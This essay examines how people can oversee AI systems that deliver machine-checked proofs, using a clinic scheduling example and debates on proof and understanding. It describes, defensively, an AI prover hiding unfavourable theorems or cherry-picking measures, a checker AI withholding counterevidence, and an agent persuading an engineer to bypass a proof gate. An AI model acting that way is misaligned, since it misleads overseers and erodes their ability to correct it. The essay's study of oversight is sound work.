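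People have used parts of this design since at least the 2000s, when Lujo Bauer, Michael Reiter and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built Grey, a system in which a phone unlocked an office door by sending a formal proof that its owner had permission to enter. In 2018, Nathan Fulton and André Platzer applied a similar idea to a learning system that controlled a simulated car's speed. They proved in advance which actions were safe in a model of the road, and a monitor then limited the system to those actions as long as the car's behaviour fitted the model. Because one proof covers many actions, the car can brake without waiting for a new proof. FormalJudge, the tool that checks AI agents' actions against Dafny specifications, is closer to current practice, but it relies on a language model to report the facts correctly.

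All of these rules concern things a computer can record, such as permissions, distances and payments. The rules also have to cover sequences of actions. A limit of £50 per payment doesn't stop an agent from making 20 payments of £50, so the gate would need a limit on the total as well.

The gate also has to control every way the agent can affect the world, and conversation is again the hardest to control. If the agent that manages the company's network can't prove that a new connection is safe, it could write to an engineer and persuade them to open the connection by hand. A rule could forbid the agent from sending messages, but many companies want an agent because it can talk to people.

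## What overseers can decide from a result they do not understand

A gate that requires proofs can stop an agent from opening a forbidden connection, but somebody still has to decide whether the company needs new connections. Besides accepting or rejecting results, overseers choose what to work on, notice problems that nobody asked about, and change course when a plan goes wrong.

Suppose a walk-in clinic has one doctor and three patients waiting. The first to arrive needs 40 minutes, and the other two need 10 minutes each. If the doctor sees them in order of arrival, they wait 0, 40 and 50 minutes, an average of 30. An AI system proposes taking the shortest appointments first, which cuts the waits to 0, 10 and 20 minutes, an average of 10. It supplies a Lean proof that for any group of waiting patients, no other order gives a lower average wait.

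The proof is most useful for deciding whether to accept this claim. Once the clinic's manager has read the statement and several kernels have accepted the proof, the manager can rely on the theorem without following its proof.

A machine-checked proof is much less useful for choosing what to work on. A clinic may need a second doctor more than a better order for seeing patients, and a theorem about the order can't show that. The manager could ask for a comparison of the two options, but only after somebody has thought of hiring a doctor.

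The new rule can also keep a patient who needs 40 minutes from ever seeing the doctor, if another patient with a ten-minute problem arrives every ten minutes. Nobody asked about this effect, and the theorem is still true because it covers only people who are already waiting.

Someone who followed the proof would probably have noticed that each step lowers the average wait at the expense of somebody with a longer appointment. The proof takes any order in which a longer appointment comes just before a shorter one and swaps the two. If the appointments last 40 and 10 minutes, the patient with the shorter one waits 40 minutes less, the patient with the longer one waits 10 minutes more, and nobody else's wait changes. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, point out that people who check a proof line by line also check in passing whether the statement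 is sensible, because they have to understand what it is about. This second check is lost when a kernel verifies the proof instead.

Suppose patients now complain and the manager wants to change the schedule. Rechecking the proof won't help, because the proof is correct. Someone who understands the swaps can see that a rule such as "anyone who has waited an hour goes next" would protect the long appointments but make the other patients wait somewhat longer. With only the theorem, the manager has to ask the AI system for another plan.

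Confidence in a proof can also make a failure worse, because people who feel sure that a system is right remove the safeguards they added when they were less sure. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) calls this the Titanic effect. The designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verification, made no special provision for handling errors because they expected every program to be verified. The clinic would make a similar mistake if it trusted a proof enough to stop sending a nurse round the waiting room.

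### The case for understanding

De Millo and two other computer scientists argued that a proof is a message. A mathematician explains it to colleagues, then writes it up if they find it believable. Referees read it, and later readers restate it in their own terms, generalize it and use it elsewhere. The community's confidence in the proof comes from this long process, in which other mathematicians find most of the mistakes.

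Mathematicians can be slow to find errors in a proof. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. In another case, an American group and a Japanese group announced contradictory results about the same topological object. They exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's. A third group's proof then supported the American result.

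De Millo and colleagues argued that other people never check proofs about programs because nobody can bear to read them, so people must believe them "blindly, as a pure act of faith, or not at all". They also predicted that no verifier would ever report success on a real program, which proved wrong when seL4 and CompCert were verified. Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who answered them in a *Letter to the Editor*, later said that their observations were excellent but their conclusions about verification were wrong.

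The Riemann proof is evidence against the claim in "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading and discussing its proof, since experts accepted this proof before anyone understood it. But readers were still needed, because people had read and discussed Mathlib's definitions and the kernels instead of the proof. A kernel would also have greatly helped the paper's two groups of topologists, who had reached contradictory results and could not tell whose calculation was wrong.

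William Thurston, a Fields medallist, raised a different objection in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994). He held that mathematicians are trying to advance human understanding, and that theorems matter because they help people think. He compared a bare answer to a printout of the first 10,000 primes, which people make when they first use a computer and then find they didn't want. He thought the controversy over the computer proof of the four-colour theorem came from people's desire to understand the proof and had little to do with doubts about whether it was correct.

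Thurston had also seen mathematicians leave a subject because of true theorems. Early in his career he quickly proved several major results about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a couple of years mathematicians were advising one another to stay away from the field because he was "cleaning it out". He thought plenty of good questions remained, but his papers were hard for newcomers to learn from, and people saw little credit left to win.

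Thurston's essay was partly a defence of his own work, and *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes that people who quote it often forget this. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticized him for announcing a great theorem without publishing a complete proof. In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, they took him to be asking for less emphasis on rigour, although he explicitly rejects weaker standards of proof in the essay. Thurston had offered insight that other people found hard to check. A Lean proof that nobody understands has the opposite fault, since a computer can check it but people gain no insight from it.

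In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish a proof that is logically valid from one that people can understand and use. Until recently, a valid proof was usually both, because nobody could produce an enormously complicated one without first grasping its main ideas. De Toffoli and Duede regard a valid proof that nobody understands as an answer to a problem, but not yet a solution.

On 20 November the mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listed three AI-assisted results in order of how well people had "digested" them:

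1. Solutions of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can break down in finite time. This result has a proof that people can read.
2. Solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can break down even without an outside force. The paper is readable in principle and its strategy is clear, but it still needs a proper write-up. The strategy is to build an approximate solution numerically, then prove that an exact one exists nearby.
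3. The generalized Riemann hypothesis is true. This proof existed only in Lean.

All three came with Lean proofs, so an overseer who had checked the statements could have been about equally confident in each. But a specialist could try the Navier–Stokes strategy on a different equation that week, while nobody could reuse the Riemann proof in a similar way. In September, Tao (2026) had warned that an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem might spoil it as a source of further advances. The problem matters little for practical work such as weather forecasting, so its value is mostly in what people learn by solving it.

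Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026) gives a smaller example from Peter Scholze. The elliptic curve that set a record with rank 29 came with a geometric explanation, but the curves of rank 30 and 31 came only with equations, and Scholze remarked, "We didn't learn anything really".

### The case for relying on the result

Hales, who led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, cares most that mathematics is consistent and has an "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". An engineer who uses a theorem to design an aircraft needs the theorem to be true, but finding its proof illuminating doesn't make the aircraft safer.

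Mathematicians also rely on results they do not understand. Thurston learned as a student that he could cite a theorem without reading the papers behind it. De Millo and colleagues quote an estimate by Stanislaw Ulam that mathematicians published 200,000 theorems a year in the 1970s, of which any sizable group understood only a tiny fraction. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) argues that formal correctness isn't enough to give a proof epistemic value. That seems too strong for an overseer, who learns something valuable when the proof about a firewall turns out to be valid.

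When mathematicians cite a paper they haven't read, they can usually find someone who understands it. Dykstra lists other ways that relying on software differs from relying on colleagues. A colleague who approves something can be questioned and bears responsibility for it, and people often admit when they are unsure. A language model can sound just as fluent when it has no good grounds for its answer. With a checked proof, the overseer doesn't have to rely on how fluent the answer sounds, but still has nobody to question when circumstances change.

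I think both sides are right about different jobs. An overseer needs reliability to accept a result, but choosing the next problem, spotting an unwanted effect and repairing a plan all go better if somebody understands why the result is true.

### Is believing Lean an appeal to authority?

Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral mathematician, wants more than a machine check even when people only need to decide whether to believe a result. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Friedman believes theorems that Lean has checked, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". By the standard Friedman takes from Descartes, mathematicians don't know that OpenAI's results are true until they have studied them and convinced themselves.

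Friedman describes a proof as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who concedes only when the argument forces them to. Lean automates the sceptic's role, but people also learn by playing it. For example, anyone who tries to imagine a straight line crossing a circle at three points soon becomes convinced that it can't.

Someone who reads a formal statement and checks its proof with two kernels on their own computer is relying on instruments, like someone who takes a child's temperature with two thermometers, rather than believing the result because of who said it. They can test the kernels on proofs they know to be false, and a stranger can repeat the whole check on another computer.

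Most people who believe the Riemann hypothesis has a proof have done none of this. They have heard that Sutherland and others ran the checks, and they trust Mathlib's reviewers about the definitions. For them, Friedman's description is accurate. The authority they rely on is unusually good, though, because dozens of people got the same result and nobody had to trust the prover.

Friedman's stricter standard would rule out most of the mathematics that mathematicians use. It isn't clearly safer, either, since readers of Kempe's flawed proof of the four-color theorem were personally convinced for eleven years. The standard is excellent advice for learning mathematics, but an overseer who wants to know whether a long proof is valid should give more weight to the proof-checking kernels than to their own conviction.

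### How true theorems can mislead

A prover that can't get a false theorem past the kernel can still choose which true ones to report. Suppose the clinic's AI system has proved two theorems about calling the shortest appointment first:

- For any group of patients already waiting, no other order gives a lower average wait.
- For any number of hours, some pattern of arrivals makes a patient wait longer than that.

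If the system reports only the first theorem, the manager will have a valid proof and adopt the rule without knowing about the danger. Every check will pass because the checks cover only the theorems that were submitted. The system may have hidden the second theorem deliberately, or it may have just answered the question it was asked.

A prover can also mislead overseers by choosing which measures to use. A plan might improve three of twenty reasonable measures, such as the average wait and the number of patients seen before noon, and worsen the other seventeen. The prover could then support a bad plan with three impressive theorems about the measures that improved.

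The manager's best defence is to ask for the unfavourable result: "Prove that nobody waits more than two hours, or show me a day on which somebody does." An honest system would return the day on which a new ten-minute patient arrives every ten minutes. If the system returns nothing, the manager should assume that long waits are possible.

The manager could also reward a second AI system for finding theorems that count against the plan. The kernel checks the proofs, so the theorems can be useful even if the second system is dishonest. But that system could withhold theorems it finds, and a copy of the first system may be especially likely to do so. The manager therefore learns something definite only if the second system submits a theorem that counts against the plan and the kernel accepts its proof.

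When developers publish only selected research results, it is hard to judge how capable a system is. Kallel and El Louadi complain that when OpenAI published ten mathematical results in August, it did not report how many problems its model had tried or how it had chosen them. OpenAI disclosed more in October, when it released 722 papers. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that the papers fall into 372 families of results and that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, or roughly 11 for each family. These figures help in estimating the success rate, but they don't show whether the model also proved theorems that nobody chose to publish.

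*A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026), which examined the August results, warns that a collection of favourable reviews can mislead readers by making a question look closed. It says readers should be told which arguments someone has reconstructed, which steps reviewers accepted from the literature and what is still open.

### More statements than readers

Even if a prover reported everything, people might not have time to read it. Kallel and El Louadi measured the Lean files in OpenAI's August release and found 20.6 MB of proofs and 55.6 KB of statements. People need to read only the statements, which are about a quarter of one per cent of the total. But the twelve statement files contain 218 definitions of their own, many of them for standard notions, and a reader has to compare each with its usual meaning. OpenAI's records list the release as reviewed by AI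 agents.

One of the August results was a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns infinite groups and the algebras built from them. The statement is 223 lines long. Kallel and El Louadi say the right reader could work through it in an afternoon, but they think certifying it would take days for a specialist in these algebras who also reads Lean fluently. Four weeks after the release, people were still arguing about whether the result was right, and some had asked language models which side to believe. That was an ordinary appeal to authority, because a model's opinion contains nothing that anyone can recheck.

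A result from May had a much easier reception. An OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about points at distance one from each other, and on the same day five mathematicians published a shorter version of the proof that people could read and had checked.

Nobody has measured how long it would take to read the statements in the October release, but we can estimate it roughly from the August files. The average statement file in August is about 63% as long as the one for Connes's conjecture. If a first reading of the Connes file takes a four-hour afternoon, a first reading of an average one takes about 2.5 hours. I assume certifying an average statement takes two eight-hour days.

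| Statements to read | First reading, estimated | Certifying, estimated |
|---|---|---|
| The 290 theorems with Lean code | 725 hours | 4,640 hours |
| 722 theorems, if every paper had one in Lean | 1,805 hours | 11,552 hours |

At 40 hours a week, the bottom row comes to about 45 weeks for a first reading and more than five years for certifying. These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, since the October statements may be simpler or harder than the August ones. They are also calculated as if readers were interchangeable, but an expert on fluids can't certify a statement about infinite groups.

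According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, about as long as a person would need for a first reading. A company can run more copies of a model next month, but new specialists take years to train. If ten experts in a field can each spare four hours a week, they can certify five statements every two weeks. If AI systems produce 50 in that time, the experts won't have time to certify 45 of them.

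An overseer doesn't have to read every theorem an AI system proves. Most theorems were ignored in Ulam's day too, and a hospital needs to understand only the statements it intends to act on. But when there are thousands of results, whoever decides which ones deserve attention will probably rely on titles and summaries that the prover wrote and the kernel doesn't check. The volume is also dangerous when other software acts on the results automatically, because a theorem can then affect people before anyone has read it.

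### Keeping people able to judge

Avigad and colleagues want people to build formal libraries that others can use and understand. The sphere-packing project shows why. After Gauss finished the proof in eight dimensions, the original team tried to clean up Gauss's code, decided this wasn't worth the effort, and threw the code away. The team is now writing a better version, still with plenty of help from AI. Avigad and colleagues also expect Anthropic's Fermat proof to have little lasting value, because they think a formal proof of a theorem nobody doubts is valuable only for what people can then do with it.

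Good libraries would also make statements easier to read. Kallel and El Louadi recommend using library definitions wherever they exist and want journals to name the person who certified each formal statement. They would also label results by how much checking people have done, from "kernel checked only" to a published argument that the statement means what it should. These labels would take little effort to add and would be an improvement, as long as people don't treat the lowest one as an endorsement.

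AI systems can also help people understand a proof, but their explanations need checking. Dykstra warns that a plausible explanation can take the place of evidence, and wants explanations tied to evidence that people can inspect. For a Lean proof, each step of the explanation could link to the lemma meant to establish it. A reader could then check whether the lemma supports the step, but the links wouldn't show whether the explanation left out something important.

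*On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport* (2026), a physics paper, suggests that physicists take a more active approach to machine proofs that most of them can't understand. They would test the result numerically, then rederive manageable pieces of the argument by familiar methods, perhaps with an AI system's help. This may lead to a simpler proof.

Readers can also use the kernel to test their understanding. Someone who thinks they know why a theorem needs one of its conditions can predict what happens without it, then ask an AI system to prove or refute the altered statement. A reader of the clinic's theorem might predict that it fails if new patients keep arriving. If the prediction is wrong, they know which part to study again.

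The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, a committee of senior mathematicians, has asked AI companies to fund work that helps people understand the results they release, and OpenAI has promised workshops and conferences for that purpose. Giving people credit for this work may be harder than funding it. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) recounts that the economist Robin Hanson suggested rewarding mathematicians who explain what AI has already proved, then withdrew the idea within hours. He noted that mathematicians have well-established ways to judge proofs but few agreed ways to judge anything else.

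Miranda would let the verifier check the answers but wants people to keep choosing the questions. Miranda suspects that machines can't take over this choice because they may never know what people want, but is unsure.

It is sensible for people to choose the questions and leave the proofs to machines, but people can still become bad at choosing. A clinic's manager would ask for a limit on waiting times only if somebody realized that a new scheduling rule could keep a patient waiting all day. The best way to protect people's ability to choose good questions is for them to understand a few well-chosen results. A hospital can leave the proof about its encryption software to the proof-checking kernels, but somebody on the staff should understand how the hospital decides which patient to see next.
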